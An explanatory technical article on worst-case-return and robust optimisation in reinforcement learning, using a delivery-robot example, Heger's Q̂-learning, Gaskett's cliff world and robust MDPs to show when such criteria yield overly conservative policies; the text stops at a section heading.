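# Worst-case-return optimisation in reinforcement learning and why it yields overly conservative policies

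## Returns, models and what "worst case" means

Worst-case-return optimisation means ranking reinforcement learning policies by their lowest possible return instead of their average return. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number the designer assigns to each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, with later rewards usually counting for less.

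Designers optimise for the worst case to make systems safer. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mention expensive robotic platforms as a setting where avoiding damage matters alongside reward. But the approach has a reputation for producing policies too cautious to be of much use. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, called the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive", and García and Fernández agree, because it takes account of severe events so rare that they may never occur. Whether the complaint is fair depends on which bad outcomes the designer treats as possible and how much the caution reduces ordinary performance.

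### Markov decision processes

Most work on the subject starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions under chance. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds it from a few parts, to which a policy is then added:

- S is the set of states, that is, of the situations in which the agent may have to act.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
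- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step.
- p₀(s) is the probability that the agent starts in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 (1 itself excluded), and a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its face value.
- π is the policy, which assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action.

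"Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, regardless of what happened earlier. The discounted return of one run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where rₜ is the reward at step t. This sum is random, so the same policy may produce a good return in one run and a terrible one in another. The ordinary objective is the expected return R(π, P), which is the mean of the sum when the agent follows π and the transition probabilities are P. The value function v(s) is the same mean for an agent that starts in state s.

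For an agent that acts optimally, the value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

The square bracket holds the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The sum averages the bracket over the possible next states, and the maximum selects the best action. Grand-Clément proves that the equation has exactly one solution. Substituting two guesses for v into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γ times the largest difference between the guesses, so repeated substitution converges to the solution from any starting guess. An agent that takes a maximising action in every state has the highest expected return from every starting state, without needing randomness or memory of the past.

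A small example from Grand-Clément illustrates the Bellman equation. From a start state, the first action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise. The second action swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. The value of the start state is γq/(1 − γ²), where q is the probability of reaching the good state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and p is assumed to be 0.8. Always taking the first action then has an expected return of about 3.8, but if p is actually 0.2, the return is only about 0.9. The Bellman equation treats P as known, so it does not account for this kind of error.

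### What an average hides

García and Fernández call the ordinary objective risk-neutral because an agent that maximises expected return ignores the variance of the return and every other feature of its spread. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, had already complained that most researchers in the field ignored this problem, although decision theory offered many other criteria.

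In a hypothetical example of this difficulty, the operator of a delivery robot chooses one of three policies each morning: send it by a shortcut over a bridge, send it along the main road, or keep it in the depot. The operator then faces an ordinary day, heavy rain or, rarely, a bridge failure.

| Policy | Ordinary day (0.94) | Heavy rain (0.05) | Bridge failure (0.01) | Mean return | Worst-case return |
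|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 6 | −100 | 8.7 | −100 |
| Main road | 7 | 2 | 7 | 6.75 | 2 |
| Stay in depot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An operator who maximises expected return takes the shortcut. A bridge failure lowers the return by 110 compared with an ordinary day, but at a probability of 0.01 it lowers the mean by only 1.1, and the shortcut still beats the main road by 1.95. This choice may be sensible for a company with a thousand robots, provided that −100 covers the damage, but it may not be for a company with one robot, since the first failure could come in the first week and leave no later days in which to recover the loss.

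The choice also depends heavily on the probability of bridge failure, which is hard to estimate. Suppose the probability of heavy rain stays at 0.05 and the probability of bridge failure rises as that of an ordinary day falls. The main road becomes the better choice once the probability of failure passes about 0.028. In a hundred days of records, the operator would expect about one failure if the true probability is 0.01 and about three if it is 0.03, but either count could easily occur by luck in both cases.

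### Wald's maximin rule

The statistician Abraham Wald studied decisions in which the probabilities are unknown. MacTutor's biography, *Abraham Wald*, credits a 1939 paper with defining minimax decision rules, and *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gave the theory its full form. In the book, an experimenter knows only that the true probability distribution F belongs to some class. The risk of a decision procedure is its expected loss when F is true, including the cost of making observations. A minimax solution is a procedure whose largest risk over the class is as small as possible. With rewards in place of losses, the rule maximises the minimum, hence the name maximin.

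Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin* summarises the rule as "In the face of uncertainty, assume the worst!" The decision maker seeks the max over x of the min over s of p(x, s), where x is a decision, s is a scenario and p is the payoff. The inner minimum, called the security level of x, is the lowest payoff that x can give. The rule looked like a remedy for rare disasters because it guarantees a minimum payoff and requires only a list of possible scenarios, not their probabilities. The guarantee covers only the scenarios on the list. If the list omits the robot's motor catching fire in the depot, the payoff can fall below the security level of 3 when that happens.

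Wald himself was rather guarded about the rule. He thought a minimax solution was generally reasonable when no prior distribution over the possibilities exists or the experimenter does not know it. He recast the decision as a game between the experimenter and Nature. He admitted that one can hardly say Nature wishes to maximise anybody's risk, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did.

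If we apply the maximin rule to the last column of the table, the robot stays in the depot every day and never delivers anything, because heavy rain would cut the main road's return to 2.

Wald also showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax solution is the best solution on average for a particular prior, which he called the least favourable one. So an operator who optimises the worst case without using probabilities acts as if they had assigned rather odd probabilities. Staying in the depot has the highest mean return only if the chance of heavy rain is at least 80% and the chance of the bridge failing is at least about 3%, whereas the table puts those chances at 5% and 1%.

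### Where the minimum can enter

García and Fernández sort safe reinforcement learning into two branches. In one, the designer changes how the agent explores, by giving it prior knowledge, a teacher's advice or a measure of risk to steer by. In the other, the designer changes the criterion, and here the survey has four groups:

- worst-case criteria;
- risk-sensitive criteria, which balance the return against its variance or against the chance of an error state;
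- constrained criteria, which maximise the return within set limits;
- a remainder, borrowed mostly from finance.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish et al., 2026) keeps the fourfold scheme and reports that the constrained approach has become the prevalent one. It also distinguishes safe reinforcement learning, which imposes explicit constraints, from robust reinforcement learning, which deals with uncertainty about the environment, although the two share some techniques.

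Within the worst-case group, García and Fernández distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance. Even with a perfectly known model, a run can go well or badly, and the designer may rank policies by the worst run that can occur:

max over π, min over w in Ω(π), of the return along w

Here w is a trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions, and Ω(π) is the set of trajectories that can occur under π. This criterion ignores how probable a trajectory is, as long as it is possible, so a one-in-a-million chance of bridge failure counts as much as a one-in-two chance. The worst-case column of the robot's table uses this criterion.

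The second is ignorance of the model. An agent that learns its transition probabilities from noisy or scanty data may have them wrong, and the environment may change later. The designer then specifies an uncertainty set U of candidate models and ranks policies by their expected return under the worst of them:

max over π, min over P in U, of R(π, P)

A robust MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in such a set. Outcomes are still random, and the agent averages over them within each candidate model. Wald's own rule is also of this kind, because his risk is already an expectation and he takes its maximum over distributions.

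The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose the robot's operator is sure only that the probability of heavy rain is between 0.05 and 0.20 and that the probability of bridge failure is between 0.01 and 0.05. Every policy that leaves the depot has its lowest expected return when both probabilities are at their maximum. The expected return is then 3.7 for the shortcut, 6 for the main road and 3 for staying at the depot. The operator is still planning for the worst case, but the robot now takes the main road instead of staying at the depot.

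With a large enough uncertainty set, planning against the worst model is the same as planning against the worst path. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) derives how large the set must be when it contains every model within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of the nominal model, which is the best single estimate of how the environment behaves. Once that divergence reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive transition probability, the worst model puts all its probability on the worst next state. For the robot, the smallest probability is 0.01, so the threshold is about 4.6, and with a set of that size the depot ranks first again.

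The minimum can also be taken over two things outside the survey's pair. One is the set of disturbances an adversary can pick while the agent acts, such as a shove from the side while the robot is turning. The adversary does not have to fix one model in advance and can time each shove to the robot's position. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which the adversary is also a learner. With this method, the designer does not have to specify an uncertainty set but gets no formal certificate of robustness.

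The reward can also be unknown. A designer who never recorded the reward for crossing a schoolyard may have the agent assume the lowest value that the evidence allows. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues treat both the reward and the model as unknown. They look for the sequence of actions with the best worst-case return over all dynamics and reward functions compatible with the recorded trajectories and some prior knowledge. Grand-Clément shows that, for a fixed policy and known transitions, the expected return is a sum of the rewards, each weighted by how often the agent collects it, with later visits discounted. Transition probabilities multiply along a path, so the return is not linear in them, and finding the worst set of them is generally harder than finding the worst rewards.

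### When caution is excessive

A cautious policy can be a good one. Moving from the shortcut to the main road lowers the mean return by 1.95 but raises the worst case by 102, from −100 to 2, which most people would call prudent. Moving from the main road to the depot lowers the mean return by another 3.75 and raises the worst case by only 1. The reduction in mean return per unit of improvement in the worst case is therefore about 0.02 for the first move and 3.75 for the second.

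A policy is overly conservative when it gives up much nominal return for little or no gain in worst-case return. Nominal return is the expected return if the nominal model is correct, which for the robot is the "mean return" column. The judgement depends on which policies are compared. Choosing the depot over the shortcut gives up 5.7 of mean return and raises the worst-case return by 103, which looks reasonable. Choosing it over the main road gives up 3.75 for a gain of only 1. The designer decides what counts as "much" or "little". If a return below 3 would bankrupt the operator, that gain of 1 may well be worth 3.75 of mean return.

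Sniedovich gives an example with the same structure. A public facility can buy one of five levels of protection against natural disasters. The total cost of each level, including the project and any damage, depends on which of five scenarios occurs. The highest level costs $12 million in every scenario. The next level down costs $6 million in four scenarios and $13 million in the fifth. The minimax choice is the highest level, which costs $1 million less than the next level in the fifth scenario but $6 million more in each of the other four. Sniedovich says one can regard the extra cost as an insurance premium, in which case the rule is working as intended, or object that worst cases are rare and that nobody could live normally, or run an economy, while paying such premiums. The objection assumes that one knows the worst case is rare, but Wald's rule was designed for decisions made without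 that knowledge.

*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) measures both sides of the trade-off between robustness and nominal performance in a classical control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The nominal gap is the extra expected cost of the robust policy when the nominal model is true. The worst-case gap is the extra worst-case expected cost of the nominally optimal policy. In ten random instances, each with only two time steps, the robust policy had much lower worst-case costs as the uncertainty set grew, while its nominal costs did not rise substantially. The problems were small and very regular, but they show that planning for the worst case does not always add much to the expected cost under the nominal model.

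## Judging a policy by its worst possible outcome

In 1994 Heger proposed ranking policies by their worst-case return, meaning here the return of the worst run that chance can produce. Heger looked for the policy with the lowest worst-case total discounted cost, which is the same as the highest worst-case return if costs count as negative rewards.

An agent can find the best policy by this criterion with a small change to the Bellman equation:

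v(s) = max over a of min over s′ of [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

The minimum is taken over every next state with P(s′ | s, a) > 0, whereas the ordinary equation averages over these states. Repeated substitution still converges to a single solution, because taking a minimum, like taking an average, never widens the largest gap between two guesses for v.

García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's, a small MDP with three states and two policies, π and μ:

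| Policy | Expected return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| π | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
| μ | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

An agent that maximises expected return picks π, and one that maximises worst-case return picks μ, whose return is the same in every run. Hardly anyone would call μ overly conservative, because switching to it from π lowers the expected return by 1 and raises the worst-case return by 266.

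This example favours the criterion because the two expected returns are almost equal. If π had an expected return of 3,000 and the same worst case, the criterion would still pick μ, and the agent would give up nearly 2,700 in expected return for the same 266.

### A one-in-a-million chance of rain

The delivery robot stayed in the depot, with a return of 3, because heavy rain would cut the main road's return to 2. Suppose the operator moves the robot to a desert town where the probability of heavy rain is one in a million. Over a million days, the operator can expect a total return of about 6,999,995 on the main road, compared with 3,000,000 in the depot. The criterion still ranks the depot first, so the operator gives up almost 4 million to gain 1 on a single rainy day.

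If the probability of rain were exactly zero, the main road's worst-case return would be 7 and the robot would drive every day. The decision therefore depends on whether rain is possible, and no run of dry weather, however long, can rule that out.

The problem gets worse in longer tasks, because the worst trajectory is the one in which everything goes wrong. Suppose the robot's route has 20 crossings, each with an independent 1% chance of a ten-minute wait. The average total wait is two minutes, and the robot waits three or more times on only about one trip in a thousand. In the worst trajectory, which has probability 10⁻⁴⁰, it waits at all 20 crossings, for a total of 200 minutes. Under the worst-case criterion, a detour that always adds 199 minutes would still rank above this route. Mihatsch and Neuneier's objection that the criterion is too restrictive seems hard to answer in cases like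 this one, where the designer knows the probabilities and the worst case will almost certainly never happen.

### Learning from the worst sample

The modified Bellman equation requires a list of the possible next states. For an agent without such a list, Heger introduced Q̂-learning, a counterpart to Q-learning, which is a standard method for learning from experience. In Q-learning the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it updates the estimate:

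Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the bracket form the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the state just reached. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. Since each update moves the estimate only part of the way, good and bad samples tend to average out. Q̂-learning has no such averaging:

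Q̂(s, a) ← min of Q̂(s, a) and r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′)

The target replaces the old estimate only if it is lower. The estimate can therefore never rise, and one that starts too low will stay too low, so the agent has to start with high values.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses each morning between taking the main road and staying at the depot. Its estimate for the main road is 7 when it first drives in heavy rain and gets a return of 2. Q-learning with η = 0.1 lowers the estimate to 6.5, and ten ordinary days bring it back to about 6.8. Q̂-learning lowers the estimate to 2 and never raises it again. Since staying at the depot is worth 3, the robot stops taking the main road permanently.

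This is correct under the worst-case criterion, provided the sample is genuine. The robot has learned that a return of 2 is possible, and later successes don't change that. But a faulty sensor reading, or a hazard that the town has since removed, would have the same permanent effect.

What the robot learns also depends a good deal on luck. If a thousand robots in the desert town each make a thousand trips along the main road, on average one of them will meet heavy rain. That robot will stay in the depot from then on, while the others keep driving with an estimate of 7. The worst-case criterion would keep all of them in the depot, so Q̂-learning is less cautious than the criterion until the rare event occurs and equally cautious afterwards.

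Errors in the value estimates can cause similar problems. Most real problems have too many states for a table of values, so agents approximate the values, for example with a neural network. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extended earlier analyses of how much performance an agent loses this way to minimax problems. One possible source of this loss is the minimum in the Q̂-learning update. If the approximate value of the next state is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the minimum keeps the lowest estimate instead of averaging the errors out.

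### Gaskett's cliff

In 2003 Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in a stochastic cliff world, a grid where the agent has to get from a start square to a goal without falling off a cliff, and where chance affects its moves. When the agent always took the action with the highest estimate, it learned to jump off the cliff from the start square. The worst case included a fall anyway, so jumping at once avoided the penalty for the steps before it. García and Fernández describe the result as extreme pessimism that can do more harm than good.

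Suppose, for example, that each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100 and ends the run, and there is no discounting. Jumping off the edge on the first move gives a return of −100. If the agent walks, it may slip over the edge on its fourth move, for a return of −103, so the worst-case return of walking is −103 or lower. Jumping therefore ranks higher under the worst-case criterion, even if 99 walks out of 100 would reach the goal with a return of −13.

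Gaskett also let the agent take occasional random actions while it learned. Q̂-learning, though supposedly cautious, then found a path very close to the edge. If every route can end in a fall, the criterion gives the agent little reason to keep its distance. Gaskett thought such pessimism suited games against an adversary but was inappropriate elsewhere. Unlike the wind on a cliff, an opponent in a game looks for the most damaging move at every turn.

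### When every policy can fail

The cliff agent's options all include the same disaster, so their worst-case returns differ only in the step penalties. If those are also equal, the policies tie. Suppose that on any day, wherever the robot is, lightning may destroy it, for a return of −200. The shortcut, the main road and the depot then all have a worst-case return of −200. The criterion no longer favours the depot, but it does not favour the main road either. The designer needs a second rule to choose among the tied policies, which the best-effort policies discussed later are meant to provide.

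Unbounded noise has the same effect. Engineers often model disturbances with a normal distribution, which gives some probability to arbitrarily low values. If every policy's return includes such noise, every policy has a worst-case return of minus infinity, so they all tie.

The designer can cut the noise off at some number of standard deviations, but then the cut-off may decide the ranking. Take three policies:

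| Policy | Mean return | Standard deviation | Lowest return, cut-off at 1 | Cut-off at 3 | Cut-off at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 3 | 7 | 1 | −5 |
| Moderate | 7 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Idle | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The fast policy ranks first if the cut-off is one standard deviation, the moderate policy if it is three, and the idle policy if it is five. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a value more than five standard deviations below the mean is about 3 in 10 million. A designer who sets the cut-off by deciding how improbable an event must be before the agent may ignore it is relying on probabilities again.

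### Softer versions of the criterion

Gaskett proposed a compromise called β-pessimistic Q-learning, with the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ ( (1 − β) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + β min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ) − Q(s, a) ]

where β lies between 0 and 1, and β = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. García and Fernández print the formula without the final −Q(s, a), which must be a slip. Without that term, an action that ends the run with a reward of −1 would lose η every time the agent took it, and its estimate would fall for ever. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, include the subtraction in a method they call comparable to Gaskett's, as does Bloembergen, in *Reinforcement Learning for Critical Domains*, a set of slides on the same work.

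The β-pessimistic Q-learning update takes the minimum over the agent's own next actions and still averages over random outcomes, whereas Q̂-learning keeps the worst random outcome so far. In β-pessimistic Q-learning, the agent values each action as if, at every later step, it would be forced to take its worst action with probability β.

At β = 0.5, Gaskett's agent was about as pessimistic as the Q̂-learning agent, although, unlike that agent, it reached the goal in some cases. The half-and-half mixture is this pessimistic because β applies again at every step. An agent that needs ten steps to pass the cliff values the walk as if it had less than one chance in a thousand of making every move as intended. At β = 0.01, the chance would be about 90%.

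Klima and colleagues take this reading literally. They start from a list of controllers that might be in charge at the next step, such as the agent itself, an attacker or a random fault, each with a probability. Their κ operator replaces the value of the next state with an average over these controllers:

V(s′) = Σ over σ of p(σ | s′) × Σ over a of σ(a | s′) Q(s′, a)

Here σ is a controller, p(σ | s′) is the probability that it is in charge in state s′, and σ(a | s′) is the probability that it then takes action a. If the only other controller is an attacker who takes the worst action and is in charge with fixed probability ϰ, the formula reduces to Gaskett's mixture with β = ϰ. The agent can learn from this model of attacks without experiencing one. Klima and colleagues prove that the estimates converge for any fixed ϰ, and converge to the ordinary optimal values if ϰ shrinks to zero during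 learning.

They tested the operator in two grid worlds. In the Puddle World, two learners jointly steer one robot, with a penalty of 1 per move and 100 for stepping into a puddle. Ordinary Q-learning found a path of six moves. With ϰ = 0.01, the path was still six moves long but stayed farther from the puddles. With ϰ = 0.1, it was eight moves long.

Klima and colleagues also trained agents without attacks and then attacked them with probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2 per state. When ϰ matched the true probability, the κ version of Q-learning did better than the standard methods over the whole range in the Puddle World. In a cliff world it often only roughly matched some of them, which the researchers attribute to the small number of safe paths there that lose little reward. In the Puddle World, the κ methods still did better in most cases when ϰ stayed at 0.1 and the true probability varied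 from 0.025 to 0.2. These environments are tiny, and the attacker behaved as the agent had assumed, but the results suggest that a rough estimate of the probability can be good enough.

Another way to soften the criterion is to ignore the rarest outcomes. García and Fernández describe another 1994 proposal by Heger, the α-value of the return. This is the highest threshold that the return falls below with probability less than α, and the agent ranks policies by it. In the desert town, the robot would take the main road for any α above one in a million.

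With the delivery robot's original probabilities, however, the policy with the highest α-value changes rather erratically with α. At α = 0.005 every outcome counts and the robot stays in the depot. At α = 0.02 the agent ignores the bridge failure, which has a probability of 0.01, but not the rain. The shortcut then has an α-value of 6, against 3 for the depot and 2 for the main road, so the robot switches directly from staying in the depot to crossing the bridge. It would do so even if the penalty for a bridge failure were a million instead of 100, because the α-value does not depend on how bad the ignored outcomes are. The main road, which seems the prudent choice, has the highest α-value only if α is between 0.05 and 0.06.

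Other methods give bad results extra weight without discarding the rest. In an earlier conference paper also called *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Neuneier and Mihatsch used a single parameter to move from the ordinary objective, at 0, towards the worst-case objective, as it approaches 1. As the parameter rises, better-than-expected results change the estimates less and worse-than-expected results change them more. In the limit the estimates can only fall, as in Q̂-learning. Malfaz and Salichs (2011), in *Learning to avoid risky actions*, added a mechanism modelled on fear to Q-learning, for actions such as parachuting that turn out well on average but occasionally cause harm. A "daring factor" sets how much the worst results count.

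### When ignoring probabilities is reasonable

All of these methods require the designer to choose a number, and there may be no good basis for the choice. Even after 1,000 safe crossings of the bridge, the operator cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 crossings would still all be safe about one time in twenty. If the operator does not know the probability of a disaster even to within a factor of a thousand, ignoring that probability may be no worse than guessing it.

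Irreversible losses, such as losing a company's only robot, are another argument for the worst-case criterion. García and Fernández mention a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. Neuneier and Mihatsch argued in their conference paper that some outcomes are so disastrous that a policy should avoid them even if they are very rare.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) points out that a designer who could define every bad outcome could program the agent to avoid them, but that this is infeasible in sufficiently complex environments. The paper proposes an agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of world-models, with a parameter that sets how many models the agent considers. Even this deliberately pessimistic agent takes the minimum only across models and averages over chance outcomes within each one.

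None of these arguments applies strongly to heavy rain on the main road. The operator can count the rainy days, and although a wet trip lowers the return by 5, the robot can still drive the next morning.

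## Planning against the worst model in a set

Often a designer knows the probabilities roughly but not exactly. A robust MDP suits this situation, because the agent still averages over chance and assumes the worst only about the model. As before, the objective is

max over π, min over P in U, of R(π, P)

where U is the uncertainty set. In this section, the worst-case return of a policy is its lowest expected return over the models in U.

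If U contains a single model, the worst-case return is the expected return under that model. A disaster with a known probability of one in a million then lowers that return by a millionth of the damage, whereas an agent that plans for the worst trajectory treats the disaster as certain.

Grand-Clément describes the problem as a game in which the agent first chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses a model from U. The model stays the same for the whole run, but the agent may change its behaviour in response to what it observes.

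The designer can build U from data. Suppose a robot has tried an action 1,000 times and reached a certain state 200 times. The designer might include every probability between 0.17 and 0.23 for that outcome, and a wider range if the robot had made only 50 attempts. If a set built this way contains the true model with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the robust policy's true expected return is no lower than its computed worst-case return. Single runs can still have lower returns, since the guarantee covers only the expected return.

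### A short history

Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Bagnell, Ng and Schneider returned to the problem in a 2001 technical report. Much of the later work builds on two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) credit these two papers with introducing the framework. Both solve the problem with a version of the Bellman equation, assuming that the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest.

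In 2013 Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem relaxed this condition to require only that the uncertainty in different states be independent. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also proved the problem intractable for general uncertainty sets.

### Why the general problem is hard

For a general uncertainty set, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every such set would also give a fast method for a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and coauthors that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether some round trip through a set of points joined by one-way roads visits every point exactly once.

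The proof turns a map with n points into a robust MDP. Each point is a state, there is only one action, and the agent gets a reward of 1 at the starting point and 0 elsewhere. The set U contains every model that meets two conditions:

- the agent moves only along the roads on the map;
- for each point, the probabilities of moving into it from all the points add up to 1.

The adversary lowers the return by keeping the agent away from the starting point for as long as possible. Under the second condition, however, the average time between visits to the starting point is at most n steps, so the return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), which is about 1.54 for ten points and γ = 0.9. The return equals this bound only if the agent comes back after exactly n steps every time, which requires a round trip through every point. Anyone who could compute the worst-case return could therefore tell whether the map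 has such a trip.

The second condition makes the problem hard because the adversary's choice at one point limits its choices at others. If one point leads to a given point with certainty, no other point can lead there. Without this condition, the adversary could choose the road out of each point separately, and finding the worst model would be easy.

The result does not cover every uncertainty set that links states. Kumar and colleagues point out that the 2013 proof translates a hard integer programme into an uncertainty set with one flat face for each constraint. The proof does not apply to a set with a single limit on the total deviation from the nominal model, and Kumar and colleagues propose algorithms for evaluating policies in that case.

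Finding the best policy for a known model is easy, but finding the worst model for a known policy can be hard, even though the return depends on the policy and the model in similar ways. Grand-Clément attributes this difference to the structure of the two sets. A policy consists of one choice per state, and any combination of such choices is also a policy. An uncertainty set may not allow models to be combined state by state in this way, so researchers usually assume that it does.

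### Rectangular uncertainty sets

The assumption is called rectangularity because in a rectangle, any permitted x can be paired with any permitted y. It has two common forms.

An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a product of sets U(s), one for each state. The adversary picks the transition probabilities for all actions in state s from U(s), and its choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another.

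An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets U(s, a), one for each state-action pair. The adversary can then choose independently for each action, even within the same state. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is s-rectangular, but the reverse is not true.

Grand-Clément's example with a good state and a bad state shows the difference between s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty sets. From the start state, the first action leads to the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. If p is unknown, the set is s-rectangular, because only one state has uncertain transitions. It is not (s,a)-rectangular, because a value of p that is bad for one action is good for the other. If the adversary could choose a separate probability for each action, it would make both lead to the bad state, and every policy would have a worst-case return of 0.

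Many real uncertainties are not rectangular. For example, the friction of a warehouse floor may be unknown but the same everywhere, so a robot cannot find the floor slippery at one corner and rough at the next. A rectangular set includes such combinations anyway. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give this as one reason why robust policies are often overly conservative.

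If the agent follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the adversary's problem becomes an ordinary MDP. The states are the same, the adversary's actions in state s are the elements of U(s), and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Like any MDP, this one has an optimal policy that makes one fixed choice per state. The adversary can therefore find the worst model one state at a time, and it would gain nothing from switching models during the run.

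### The robust Bellman operator

An operator here is a rule that turns one guess v for the state values into another guess, Tv. For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the robust Bellman operator is

(Tv)(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ over s′ of p(s′) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

The minimum here runs over probability distributions p and the sum still averages over the next states, whereas in Heger's equation the minimum runs over the next states themselves, so the worst one alone determines the value.

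Like the update in the ordinary Bellman equation, the operator T is a contraction, which means that if two guesses v and w differ by at most d in every state, Tv and Tw differ by at most γd. The steps for the average and the maximum are the same as before, so only the minimum over p needs checking. The distribution that gives the lowest sum for w gives a sum for v that is at most γd higher, so the lowest sum for v is also at most γd above the lowest sum for w. Exchanging v and w gives the same bound in the other direction.

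Repeated application of T therefore leads from any starting guess to a single fixed point v*, which satisfies v* = Tv*.

Grand-Clément's proof of this property does not need rectangularity, and one can apply a similar operator to any compact uncertainty set and still get a fixed point. But without rectangularity, the minimum may come from one model in one state and a different model in another, while no single model in U combines the two. The fixed point may then be lower than the policy's return under every model in U. With a rectangular set, v* is the best achievable worst-case value in every state.

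Robust value iteration computes v* as follows:

1. Start with any guess, such as 0 for every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in U(s, a) that gives the lowest expected value of the reward plus the discounted next value.
3. Give each state the value of its best action under these worst distributions.
4. If no state's value has changed by more than ε(1 − γ), stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.
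5. In each state, choose the action that does best in a further backup from the values reached.

When the procedure stops, the values are within ε of v*, and the worst-case value of the resulting policy is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible in every state. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and a first round that changes the values by at most 1, Grand-Clément's bound gives at most 70 rounds, and the policy's worst-case value is within 0.18 of the best possible.

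These steps require the nominal model, which the designer may not have. Panaganti and Kalathil draw a number of sample transitions for every state and action from a simulator, treat the observed frequencies as the nominal model, and run robust value iteration with an uncertainty set around it. For sets based on total variation, a measure of distance between distributions, the number of samples that guarantees an error below ε is of order

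|S|²|A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This is |S|/(1 − γ) times the best known figure they cite for ordinary reinforcement learning. They left open whether the extra samples are really necessary or only a product of their method of proof.

### One backup worked through

A backup is the calculation of one state's new value in step 3. Suppose an agent can choose between a risky action and a safe one. Under the nominal model, the risky action leads to a value of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The safe action always gives 7.5. These values include rewards and discounting.

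The total variation between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It equals the amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the adversary may move an amount δ, it does the most damage by moving it from the best outcome to the worst. The risky action is then worth

10 × (0.9 − δ) = 9 − 10δ

| Probability the adversary may move | Risky action | Safe action | Robust choice |
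|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7.5 | Risky |
| 0.10 | 8 | 7.5 | Risky |
| 0.15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Tie |
| 0.16 | 7.4 | 7.5 | Safe |
| 0.20 | 7 | 7.5 | Safe |
| 0.50 | 4 | 7.5 | Safe |

The choice of action changes at δ = 0.15. An agent that planned for the worst trajectory would take the safe action in every row, even the first, because the risky action can always end in 0.

Switching to the safe action lowers the nominal value by 1.5, whatever δ is. At δ = 0.5 the switch raises the worst-case value by 3.5, which looks like a sensible precaution, but at δ = 0.2 it raises it by only 0.5, and at δ = 0.16 by 0.1. Because the worst-case criterion ignores the nominal value, the agent still switches when δ is just above the threshold, losing 1.5 in nominal value for almost no gain in the worst case. A small increase in δ, which the designer may have chosen rather arbitrarily, can therefore make the agent's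 choice overly conservative.

The table assumes that only the risky action is uncertain. If the adversary may also move 0.2 of the safe action's probability to a return of 0, the safe action is worth 0.8 × 7.5 = 6, and the agent prefers the risky action at 7. With equal uncertainty about both actions, the agent prefers the safe action only when δ exceeds 0.6. An agent may therefore avoid an action because the designer knows little about it, even if it is no more dangerous than the alternative.

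### Why the agent may have to randomise

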